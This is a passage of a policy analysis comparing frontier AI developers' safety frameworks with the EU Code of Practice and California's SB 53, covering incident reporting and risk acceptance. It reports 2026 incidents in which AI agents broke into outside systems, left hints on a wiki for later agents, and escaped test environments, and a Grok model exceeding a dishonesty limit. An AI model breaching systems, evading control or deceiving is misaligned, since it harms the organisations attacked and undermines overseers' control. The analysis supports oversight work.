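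## What did they commit to on reporting serious incidents?

OpenAI and xAI now promise in their frameworks to report incidents to the authorities when required. Neither framework included this promise in July 2025, and neither passage gives a deadline or names the AI Office. Anthropic's summary of its compliance document mentions only how the company responds to incidents, and Google appears to have made no public promise to report them.

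The signatories had few rules to build on. In July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

### What counts as a serious incident

The Code has no definition of its own. Under its glossary, the AI Act's definitions apply and override any competing reading. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

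- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Hacking is not on that list, but the Code sets a deadline for reporting "a serious cybersecurity breach", which includes cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights, even by the model itself. The drafters evidently considered such a breach a serious incident. A company could still argue that the Act's definition prevails, so a hack counts only if it also leads to one of the four outcomes, for instance by exposing personal data. The Code's recitals support the broader reading, because they call for signatories to interpret every measure in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk.

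The Commission has not settled the point in its guidance. In September 2025 the European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on serious incidents, but it covers only high-risk AI systems, the Act's category for sensitive uses such as recruitment. The law firms Freshfields and Latham & Watkins noted that the draft leaves out the separate reporting duty for general-purpose models.

On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents involving models with systemic risk, and its fields follow the Code's list of required information, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. Companies therefore know what to include in a report, but not exactly when they must file one.

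The Code also defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. A model that broke out of its test environment and did no harm would probably be an example. Companies don't have to report near misses separately, but they include them in the report on a serious incident if they detect a pattern that is probably connected to that incident.

### When the reports are due, and who gets them

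The AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (European Union, 2024). The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* commits signatories to fixed deadlines for the first report.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
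| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The Code gives developers more time to report a death than a hack, presumably because its drafters prioritized harms that can spread while the authorities are still unaware of them.

The deadline runs from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be months after the event. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. This rule gives a company more time if it monitors its models poorly, so the Code also requires signatories to look for incidents in sources such as police and media reports, social media and incident databases, and to tell users and other companies how to report incidents to them. The Code allows exceptions to the deadlines in "exceptional circumstances", which it doesn't define.

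The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its involvement. It also sets out what the company has done or plans to do, and anything it recommends to the authorities. The company notes anything it doesn't know yet.

Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. It must then send a final report, with a root cause analysis, within 60 days of the resolution. An incident counts as resolved once the company has repaired the harm where possible and has assessed and reduced the related systemic risks. The company is the first to judge whether it has done this, so it has some control over when the 60 days begin.

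Signatories send the reports to the AI Office and, "as applicable", to national authorities. The Code doesn't require them to tell the public or even the victim, although other laws, such as those on data protection, may require this. The recitals state that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make it easier for signatories to report doubtful cases.

### What the companies now promise

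OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives the fullest account of incident reporting. It describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which sets out how staff decide whether an event is a safety incident, how severe it is and whom to inform inside the company. A separate plan may cover some reportable cybersecurity incidents. OpenAI may learn of an incident from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. It then investigates the cause and checks whether it has a duty to report, "including under any voluntary commitments". If so, it gathers the relevant information "for reporting to appropriate authorities within the required deadlines".

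The reference to voluntary commitments matters because the Code is one. OpenAI also applies the framework to some models that it uses only internally, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. An escape from a test environment seems to fit that description. However, the section's title, "Critical safety incident identification and response", takes the term "critical safety incident" from the Californian law, so the EU may not have been OpenAI's main concern here.

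OpenAI had already described formal response plans in November 2025, before the framework, with protocols for AI safety incidents, thresholds for escalation and staff on call, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The framework's more important addition is the commitment to report to the authorities.

xAI made a clearer change. In August 2025 it wrote that it "may notify" law enforcement of an imminent threat. In June 2026 xAI wrote that it "will provide the relevant authorities with a copy of the incident report" when the law makes an incident reportable, again "within the required deadlines". It looks for incidents through internal testing, real-time monitoring, comments on X, and feedback from users and companies that build on its models. A serious incident may also prompt xAI to run extra tests on a model.

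Most of xAI's other steps remain optional. It "may" suspend the accounts involved, shut down a system or carry out a review afterwards. Its promise to report also depends on "applicable laws and regulations" and doesn't mention voluntary commitments. Read literally, it could require xAI only to report "without undue delay", as the Act does, rather than within the Code's five days for a hack. But xAI accepted the five-day deadline when it signed the Code's safety chapter.

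Anthropic states on its transparency page that its *Frontier Compliance Framework* covers how it responds to safety incidents. It also lists a channel for employees to report harmful uses of its services and an address for users to report safety problems. These channels could help it meet the Code's duty to look for incidents. But responding to an incident doesn't necessarily include reporting it, and Anthropic doesn't name an authority in the summary to which it would send a report.

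Google had made no comparable public promise by November 2025, when the Future of Life Institute found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind. The only passage the institute cited, from version 3.0 of Google's safety framework, is about notifying governments of dangerous capabilities. GovAI's commentary on version 3.1 doesn't mention reports to authorities either.

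| Developer | Promise to report to authorities | Deadline in days? | AI Office named in the passage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, if it determines that an incident is reportable | No, "the required deadlines" | No, "appropriate authorities" |
| xAI | Yes, if the incident is reportable under applicable law | No, "the required deadlines" | No, "the relevant authorities" |
| Anthropic | The summary mentions only its response to incidents | Not in the summary | Not in the summary |
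| Google | None found in version 3.0 | No | No |

Vague wording about incident reporting matters less than vague wording about risk tiers or outside tests. The Code's reporting deadlines apply whatever a company's framework says, and METR reads the Code as not requiring frameworks to cover incident reporting at all. The companies' conduct in 2026 is therefore better evidence of how they report incidents than their frameworks are.

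### The incidents of 2026

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | When it became public | Notice to an authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) | OpenAI informed the Commission before its own disclosure |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | Date not established | 30 July | Anthropic informed the Commission before its disclosure |
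| OpenAI, German wiki | 11 May–2 July | Date not established | By early September | Formal incident report to the Commission, date withheld |
| OpenAI, RubyGems | Date not established | Date not established | By September | No formal report when the Commission commented in September |
| OpenAI, Australian government portal | June | Date not established | Date not established | OpenAI notified Canberra on 10 September |
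| Google, test | May | Date not established | Google confirmed it in September | None known |

The Hugging Face case has the clearest dates. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed a breach that it attributed to an autonomous AI agent. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The next day, it revealed that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026).

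If the five-day deadline applied, OpenAI had to send its first report by 25 July. It informed the Commission before going public, which means by 21 July at the latest. But the officials who confirmed this on 31 July didn't say that OpenAI had filed a formal report. They described bilateral contacts, expected more information from both companies and hadn't yet decided whether to follow up "more formally", The Indian Express reported. It therefore isn't clear whether OpenAI sent everything the Code requires. If its notice counted as the first report, an update was due by 18 August unless OpenAI had resolved the incident by then.

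Anthropic's timing is harder to judge. It disclosed its models' break-ins on 30 July, and Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* dates the tests back to April. Anthropic could have met the five-day deadline if it only found out in the last days of July, but its notice was months late if its staff noticed a break-in in April. Under the Code, Anthropic could have covered several similar incidents in one report, but only by the deadline for the first.

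On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported another incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a security test run outside Anthropic. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. If this was a serious incident, Anthropic would still have had to report it, because the Code requires the developer to report even when someone else runs the test.

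The Commission has confirmed one formal report. Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers, to store results and leave hints for later agents. Four security researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, some of which also tried to exploit security flaws in the site. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had submitted an incident report but declined to say when it arrived, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). Without that date, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported the incident on its own initiative or only after the researchers had found the edits.

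OpenAI did not file a formal report on the incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages for the programming language Ruby, according to a Commission spokesperson cited in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*. The spokesperson said that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. The headline implies that OpenAI broke the rules, but the article says the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be, so the lack of a formal report doesn't establish a breach.

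Less is known about the last two cases. OpenAI's agents entered an Australian government portal in June, and the company notified the government on 10 September, at least ten weeks later. Google confirmed in September that one of its agents had entered a real system during a test in May. We found no statement from the Commission on either case.

### Did the companies have to report them?

The Hugging Face attack is the strongest case of a reportable incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the attack was reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be. AI agents compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, which fits the Code's category of a serious cybersecurity breach. It is less clear which of the four outcomes in the Act's definition of a serious incident the attack led to. Nobody died, and Hugging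 Face probably isn't critical infrastructure legally, which leaves harm to property or an infringement of rights such as data protection.

Captain Compliance reports that Anthropic doesn't describe its incidents as conventional cyberattacks or data breaches, and notes that they happened during controlled testing. That description shouldn't matter much under the Code, where the test is only whether the model's involvement led to a serious breach, intended or not. Claude models got into the systems of three outside organisations, so the remaining question is whether the damage was serious enough.

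The wiki case is much weaker. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required OpenAI's report. He is probably right, since editing a wiki isn't a security breach, and failed attempts to exploit its flaws look more like near misses. OpenAI still had good reason to report it, because the rule was unclear and filing a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing. It is harder to explain why OpenAI then filed nothing on RubyGems, unless it judged that incident even less serious.

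Another problem is that several of these incidents happened during testing. Whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment is an open question, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute the Act's reach.

The European Union's *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events* supports applying the duty to report to incidents during testing, because the duty arises when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident" and testing is part of development. However, recitals are explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's binding articles, and they can't create a duty by themselves. OpenAI would still have trouble relying entirely on the Act's research exemptions in the Hugging Face case, because only one of the two models was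 unreleased.

This argument is weaker under the Code, because signatories commit to reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development. A signatory that failed to report a serious incident during a test could therefore break its commitment under the Code, even if a court later found that the Act didn't apply.

Outsiders will rarely be able to tell whether a company kept that promise. The AI Act's confidentiality rules cover the reports, and the Commission chooses what to confirm. It confirmed that OpenAI had reported the wiki incident and that OpenAI hadn't reported the RubyGems one, so the Commission's silence about Google and the Australian portal isn't evidence that no report exists.

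The AI Office can also learn of incidents from sources other than the developers' own reports. Employees and contractors can report to it anonymously, and businesses that build on a model can file a complaint against its developer, as Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains. But the complaints tool for the general public doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose model providers, so a victim such as Hugging Face couldn't use it to complain that a developer had failed to report an attack.

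## How did the rules for accepting a risk change?

The companies now describe in more detail how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, but they are no clearer about how much risk they will accept. xAI changed its rules the most. In June 2026 it deleted the only two numerical limits in its framework and adopted a procedure that closely follows the Code. OpenAI and Google also set out a procedure, but neither publishes a test score that would stop a release.

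### The Code's procedure

Under Commitment 4 of the European Commission's text, a company decides in advance what would make a risk unacceptable and then applies that rule to each model. As an example with invented test scores, suppose a company is assessing whether its new model would enable cyberattacks.

1. The company sets a tier. It could borrow METR's sample tier, which a model reaches by solving half of a set of eight-hour hacking challenges. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model can do, so a company whose model already passes this one needs a harder one as well.
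2. It attaches safeguards to the tier. In METR's example, the company must be able to protect the model's weights from most attackers before it develops such a model. Before release, it must also check the identity of customers who want the advanced cyber capabilities.
3. It tests the model, which solves 42% of the challenges.
4. It adds a safety margin. If new tools raised the previous model's score by ten points after release, the company should treat 42% as having reached the tier.
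5. It decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, both for cyberattacks and for all the systemic risks together. It may go ahead only if both are.

If a risk is unacceptable, or the company can foresee that it soon will be, the company must reduce the risk and repeat the assessment before proceeding.

The company must carry out another full assessment if it has reason to think that its justification for going ahead no longer holds, for example because the model has gained new tools, a near miss has occurred, or better tests have cast doubt on the old results. If the company changes the model itself, it must finish the assessment before customers get the new version.

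The company therefore needs a way to determine whether a model has reached a tier. It doesn't have to put a number on the harm it will accept, because the Code allows risk estimates in words.

### xAI's two limits

In December 2025 xAI had two numerical criteria for deploying a model:

- The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on a test that xAI had developed with SecureBio.
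- It had to have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie.

Both limits were lenient. A model could answer 49 out of 1,000 restricted questions, or lie in almost half of the MASK cases, and still pass. xAI planned to add limits based on other tests. It had already named four that measure dangerous knowledge and skills, but had not set limits for them. These tests cover practical virology, multiple-choice questions about weapons, errors in laboratory protocols, and 40 professional-level hacking challenges.

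The Code also requires tiers based on what a model can do, whereas xAI's two limits measured how a model tended to behave. A model capable of explaining how to make a nerve agent could meet the first limit by refusing to do so. Companies may consider such tendencies too, but not in place of capabilities. xAI therefore needed new rules to comply with the Code, but the Code didn't require it to delete the old ones.

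Despite the numbers' flaws, an outsider could use them to show that xAI had broken its own rule. The framework that xAI finished on 20 August 2025 already included the MASK limit. Six days later, the model card for Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software, gave a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. A post on the forum LessWrong, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, compared the two documents and pointed out the breach. The model apparently failed with one of its safeguards switched on, since xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reports that all evaluations included a standing reminder of the company's safety policy.

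xAI argued that the score was no serious concern because people would use the model for coding and not as a general assistant. It added that the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4. According to the post, xAI did not directly acknowledge that it had broken its framework. Its defence is weak, because a deceptive model that writes and runs software could arguably do more damage than a deceptive chatbot.

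Even a numerical limit can be open to interpretation, as it was for the next model. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page in its catalogue of AI models, gives a dishonesty rate of 47% when the model reasons before it answers and 63% when it doesn't. Only the first figure is within the limit, and the December wording doesn't specify which mode counts. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) concluded that the model presented a low risk overall.

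By April 2026 the MASK limit had probably become less useful. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes honesty tests on a "modified version" of MASK, and the results may not be comparable with a limit set for the original.

### What xAI put in their place

| Subject | 30 December 2025 | 30 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted biology and chemistry questions | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 | No limit |
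| Honesty | Dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK | No limit |
| Tests | Names MASK, four tests of dangerous capabilities and a test for sycophancy | Names none |
| Risk tiers | None | Mentions tiers but publishes none |
| Rule for going ahead | Two limits on deployment, but benefits may outweigh the risks that a test identifies | No development, release or use unless the risks are acceptable |
| Safety margin | None | Yes, of unstated size |
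| Full risk assessment | No fixed interval | At least once a year |
| Attackers that security should stop | A "motivated non-state actor" | Sophisticated non-state actors, insiders, state-sponsored actors and others |

The most important gain is that xAI now bans proceeding with unacceptable risk in development as well as release, which closes a gap METR found in the August 2025 version. xAI also promises to estimate the probability and severity of harm for all four of the Code's named risks, whereas its old limits related to only two.

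xAI also removed the clause that allowed benefits to outweigh risks. The clause had a sensible use, since xAI's example was a model with a high cyber risk that it might release to trusted defenders, who would gain more from it than attackers. But it also gave the company a way around any test result. xAI now has to argue that the risk itself is acceptable, although it could presumably count the protection that defenders gain as a reduction in risk.

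However, the new ban depends entirely on the word "acceptable", and xAI gives no test for it. The company also softened the consequences of a failed assessment. Under the Code, a signatory "will" take steps such as withholding or recalling the model as necessary, adding safeguards and repeating the assessment. xAI promises "appropriate measures" and says it "may" limit some features to trusted partners, add controls for certain kinds of user, or repeat the assessment. Its list does not include withdrawing or recalling the model.

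The test for which requests trigger stronger safeguards also changed, though less obviously. In December a request triggered them if it posed a foreseeable and non-trivial risk of contributing to mass violence, weapons of mass destruction or major cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In June the request had to "demonstrate intent" to develop, use or spread weapons of mass destruction. A request from a user who hid its purpose might have triggered the safeguards under the December test but not under the June one.

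xAI also stopped giving its reasons for accepting particular risks. In December, it explained why it thought its models generally posed an acceptable nuclear and radiological risk. It was reasonably confident that they had not been trained on secret nuclear information, and it expected strict controls on nuclear material to stop anyone from acting on their answers. That reasoning is open to dispute, but the June text contains nothing comparable. There, xAI writes that frontier models can already give meaningful help with developing exploits and running cyberattacks. This risk seems to have reached some tier, but readers can't tell which one or what xAI has to do about it.

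### State-sponsored attackers

xAI names state-sponsored actors in its security goal, which apparently makes the goal harder to meet than the Code's minimum of protecting against insiders and non-state attackers. The goal is also more ambitious than the security level Google recommends for models that people could misuse for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation.

In December, xAI wrote that its security was "sufficient to prevent" theft by a motivated non-state actor. In June, it replaced that claim with a promise to maintain a documented security goal and review it every year. It did not claim that it could keep out a state's hackers.

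The protections in xAI's framework have changed much less than the attackers it considers. Both versions list encryption of model weights, role-based access, and real-time monitoring. The June version adds that xAI bases its standards on NIST 800-171, a US government standard for protecting sensitive but unclassified information, and supports them with SOC 2 audits, in which outside auditors check a company's controls. These additions are useful, but they are ordinary corporate security, which a state-sponsored group may well be able to defeat. The documented goal, which xAI has not published, may contain a fuller plan.

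### OpenAI's rule

OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Its April 2025 Preparedness Framework used the same phrase, so the central test is no more precise than it was before the Code.

OpenAI explains more about how it reaches the decision. It sets scores in advance that indicate a model may have reached a new tier, but doesn't publish them. It treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because better tools and techniques may later bring out more of them. As an example of a safety margin, it says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. An outsider could at least ask OpenAI whether it had ruled out that a particular model crossed a threshold, and how.

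After that, OpenAI makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. It records why it considers the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. The Code requires both in a Model Report.

OpenAI's published rule on development is weaker than xAI's. OpenAI writes that it may approve further development and internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable. Its explicit ban covers only deployment, while the Code's also covers development and internal use. The difference matters because the incidents of 2026 included break-ins by models during internal testing.

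OpenAI also slightly changed the Code's duty to update Model Reports every six months, promising only to decide whether an update is necessary. The result may often be the same, but OpenAI widened one of the exceptions. The Code's exception applies only if the model's capabilities, tendencies and circumstances, such as its access to tools, have not changed, while OpenAI's applies if the capabilities have not "materially" changed. If a model became more deceptive but no more capable, its report would need an update under the Code but might not under OpenAI's wording. OpenAI separately promises to update a report when the report's reasoning no longer holds, which should cover serious changes.

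OpenAI goes further than the Code in its yearly framework assessment by promising a plan to correct any breach. The Code requires a plan only if there is a risk of further breaches. xAI and Google appear to make no comparable public promise. However, OpenAI doesn't commit to publishing the breach or the plan. The Code requires OpenAI to give the AI Office its framework and any updates, but not to submit the yearly assessment automatically.

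### Google's steps from inherent risk to acceptance

Google DeepMind calls a model's risk before safeguards its inherent risk, and the risk that remains with safeguards in place its residual risk. Assessing the two separately shows how much the safeguards reduce the risk. If someone finds a way around them, the company already knows roughly what risk it faces.

Google automatically accepts a model that reaches none of its capability levels, so acceptance depends mostly on how Google sets those levels and tests for them. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google draws up a response plan. If Google concludes that the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include moving the threshold. This is reasonable if the first threshold was too cautious, but Google doesn't promise to tell anyone outside the company that it has moved one.

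For a model that reaches a level for misuse, Google sets two conditions:

1. Its safeguards must have reduced the residual risk to an acceptable level. This applies only to external deployment, so Google can continue to develop the model or use it internally without meeting the condition.
2. The model's weights must have the recommended level of security, or security that Google otherwise considers adequate. Google may also decide that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

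The first condition is circular, because it defines an acceptable risk as one that Google has reduced to an acceptable level. Google does list the factors it considers, including how well the safeguards work, how many people will have access, and how often people have tried to misuse similar models.

Google also considers other companies' models. If a competitor already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. That is often true, since an attacker who can use the other model gains little from Google's. The Code also allows companies to gather information about other models on the market. But if every developer justifies its releases by pointing to the others, the least careful one sets the standard for all. The risk may also grow with the number of capable models, because an attacker who fails with one can try the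 next.

Google's exemption for development is also hard to reconcile with the Code, which doesn't allow a company to develop a model further while its risks are unacceptable. Google could reply that outsiders can't misuse a model they can't reach, and that its security condition applies during development. That answers the concern about misuse by outsiders, but not the risk that a model escapes or causes harm from inside the company. For its misalignment and AI research levels, Google therefore extends the safeguards to high-risk internal uses, but not to further development.

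### How often the companies look again

| Occasion | The Code | OpenAI | xAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Full assessment | Evaluations before deployment | Evaluations before public release | Full capability assessment for a new frontier model, and for later versions if they are substantially more capable |
| At a fixed interval | Every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | A decision every six months on whether to update the Model Report | Full assessment at least once a year | None, apart from "periodic" assessments of models that reach the stealth level |
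| When the facts change | Full assessment | Assessment, then an update to the Model Report as appropriate | xAI "may" run smaller tests | Google may update its assessments after monitoring |
| Review of the framework | At least every twelve months | At least every twelve months | "Periodically" | At least once a year |

xAI's yearly interval is an improvement on having none, but it is twice as long as the Code's interval for the most capable models. The row on changed facts shows a larger gap. xAI lists a serious incident, riskier uses of a model and doubts about its earlier conclusion as occasions for smaller tests that it may choose to run. Under the Code, each of these can require a full assessment. xAI has still committed to the Code's timetable by signing it.

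### Can outsiders tell when a company breaks its rule?

Google says it uses judgement rather than fixed numbers because the science of assessing AI risk is still developing, so its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Microsoft similarly argues that building its framework around processes lets it adopt better tests as they mature.

xAI's history supports them to some extent. The LessWrong post that caught the company exceeding its MASK limit also ridiculed the limit and questioned whether MASK was a sensible test for loss of control at all. A company that commits to a poor test may keep using it because the number is in its framework, or train its models to pass that test without making them safer. xAI itself warned in December that a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is in a test. A fixed limit also treats 49% as acceptable and 51% as unacceptable,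 although the difference may be noise.

But when the science is uncertain, a company that wants to release a model can more easily convince itself that the risk is acceptable. If the June 2026 text had applied to Grok Code Fast 1, xAI could have weighed the 71.9% against the model's narrow purpose and modest capabilities and accepted the risk, and no reader could have shown that it had broken a rule. The limit didn't prevent that release either, but it was useful because it let readers see the breach.

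The AI Office can partly make up for this loss because it sees the company's full justification and can ask for the tiers if they are missing. Everyone else then depends on the AI Office to notice and act on problems.

A company could also combine a number with judgement by publishing a score at which it will pause and explain itself, leaving the final decision to its experts, and replacing the test when a better one is available. OpenAI seems to do something similar internally with the scores it sets in advance. Some thresholds may be too sensitive to publish, for instance if they would help someone develop a weapon, but that seems unlikely to apply to xAI's two limits. xAI had already published both, and a maximum dishonesty rate would not help an attacker.

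## Was the EU Code the cause, or California's law?

The change on harmful manipulation points most clearly to the EU Code, because California's SB 53 doesn't cover that risk. Either law could explain most of the other changes. The EU duties began on 2 August 2025, SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. Companies that revised their frameworks in that period were usually preparing for both laws, and OpenAI wrote a single document to serve both.

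### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on large frontier developers. These are companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, incident response, and the risks of models it uses only internally.

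California's law mostly requires disclosure. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill prescribes no standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A company could therefore comply, at least in theory, by explaining that it rarely uses outside assessors. But it must then follow its published framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue over violations, for up to $1 million each.

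The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A model must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must do so in one of these ways:

- by giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
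- by evading the control of its developer or user.

California's list does not include manipulating public opinion. The nearest item is theft, which explicitly includes theft by false pretence. That would cover a model that swindled people out of a billion dollars on its own, but not one that helped a political campaign deceive voters. The item on cyberattacks is also narrower than the Code's, because it covers only attacks without human oversight, and a hacker who uses a model as a tool is presumably overseeing it.

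### The two sets of rules side by side

| Change in the frameworks | The Code | SB 53 | Which could explain the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | Every signatory must assess it and set measurable tiers | Not a catastrophic risk | Only the Code |
| Loss of control | Every signatory must assess it and set measurable tiers | The framework must cover models that evade control | Either |
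| Outside evaluation | Independent evaluators must test each systemic risk before release, with two exemptions | The framework must describe the company's approach to using third parties, and each model's transparency report must summarise how far they were involved | Either could explain a description, but only the Code a firm promise |
| Incident reporting | First report to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Either |
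| Regular reassessment | The framework at least yearly, and reports on the most capable models every six months, with exceptions | The framework at least yearly, and summaries of risks from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Either for the yearly review, only the Code for the six-monthly one |

SB 53 and the Code both require reports on incidents, but they cover different events. SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents", most of which involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. It would count under SB 53 only if it caused enormous damage, or if the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Under the Code, a serious cybersecurity breach may be enough to require a report.

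California also lets companies follow a designated federal rule on incident reporting instead of its own, but it has no such option for EU rules. A developer subject to both California and EU rules has to check each incident against both. This may be why OpenAI and xAI promise to report to the "appropriate" or "relevant" authorities without naming any.

OpenAI cites the Code in its reassessment rule about six-monthly updates, so that rule clearly came from the Code. xAI's yearly assessment of its models doesn't match the Code's interval. It doesn't match California's SB 53 either, because that law requires a yearly review of the framework, not the models.

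### What the companies said they were writing for

OpenAI and Microsoft both name the EU and California rules in their documents' stated purposes, so those statements don't show which rules prompted the changes. Anthropic and xAI provide better evidence because each first wrote a document for California and revised it later.

In December 2025 Anthropic introduced its compliance document by explaining what California's SB 53 would require. The risks it listed were cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control, all of which fit that law reasonably well. Anthropic apparently added the tiers for manipulation in March 2026. SB 53 was already in force by then and had never required those tiers, whereas the Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin five months later.

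xAI's framework developed in the same order. The December version named only the Californian law, and the June version, which names only the Code, lists manipulation among its four main risks. The June version also has no passage on outside assessors, although SB 53 requires a framework to address them. A revision made for California would hardly have dropped one of the ten compulsory subjects.

The evidence about Anthropic comes from its own account of its revisions. But two companies added manipulation as a risk only after finishing a framework for SB 53, and the Code is the most obvious reason.

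### Google's manipulation threshold

Google's case is less clear because Google changed its framework first. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced the manipulation threshold on 22 September 2025, ten weeks after the EU published the Code and a week before California's governor signed SB 53.

They mention neither the Code nor SB 53. They credit collaboration with experts in industry, academia and government, lessons from earlier versions, and "evolving best practices in frontier AI safety". They also write that the threshold applies Google's own research on how generative AI manipulates people.

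That explanation is plausible. Ten weeks is a short time to develop a threshold from nothing, so Google had probably started before the Code was final. However, drafts of the Code were already public, and Google could have been preparing for it while doing the research. "Best practices" might even include the Code.

California's SB 53 is a poor explanation for Google's manipulation threshold in any case. Google may well have anticipated the law, but the law omits manipulation, so it would have given Google no reason to add the threshold. The date is therefore much stronger evidence against SB 53 as the cause than it is for the Code.

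### Whose wording did they use?

OpenAI's definition of loss of control draws on both the EU Code and California's SB 53 in one sentence. It begins with the Code's wording, the inability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It then adds two elements from SB 53: evading the controls of a developer or user, and autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

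The rest of OpenAI's document evidently also draws on both California's law and the Code. Its general definition of systemic risk uses California's figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, although California also counts serious injuries. The promise to publish and justify material changes within 30 days matches a deadline in California's law. But the definitions of CBRN and cyber risks closely follow the Code, and so does the phrase "strategic distortion of human behavior" in the definition of manipulation. OpenAI evidently took manipulation from the Code, since California's law does not include it.

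xAI cites the Code in two footnotes. One credits it for the terminology of harmful manipulation. The other is attached to a sentence in which xAI writes that "early analysis" established its four main risk domains, and explains that this follows the Code. xAI also uses EU legal terms such as "downstream modifiers", meaning companies that alter someone else's model. On the wording alone, the June framework looks like a document for the EU.

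However, xAI's passages on residual risk and internal governance closely match the document OpenAI published a month earlier. Both companies write, for example, that their consideration of residual risk "takes account of the scale and probability of harm". The matching passages shouldn't count as independent evidence, because both could come from one source.

In their shared governance passage, both companies refer to governance practices that ensure the implementation of their processes, which is close to the wording of one of the ten subjects in California's SB 53. This is some evidence that the California law also influenced xAI's text, even though the text cites only the Code.

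Matching wording can show which text a company consulted, but not what the company would have done without it. The company may have borrowed a definition for a risk it already planned to cover.

### Meta, which refused to sign

Meta refused to sign the Code but is subject to California's SB 53. If that law had caused the additions, Meta should have made them too.

Meta's framework in July 2025, *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)*, was tied to the voluntary commitments that Meta and other companies had made in May 2024. On 8 April 2026 Meta announced a "significantly updated and more rigorous" successor in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

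The new version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, has a section on loss of control. It also contains several promises that resemble duties under SB 53:

- Meta will publish a report on the risks and safeguards of each frontier model it releases, and explain any redactions.
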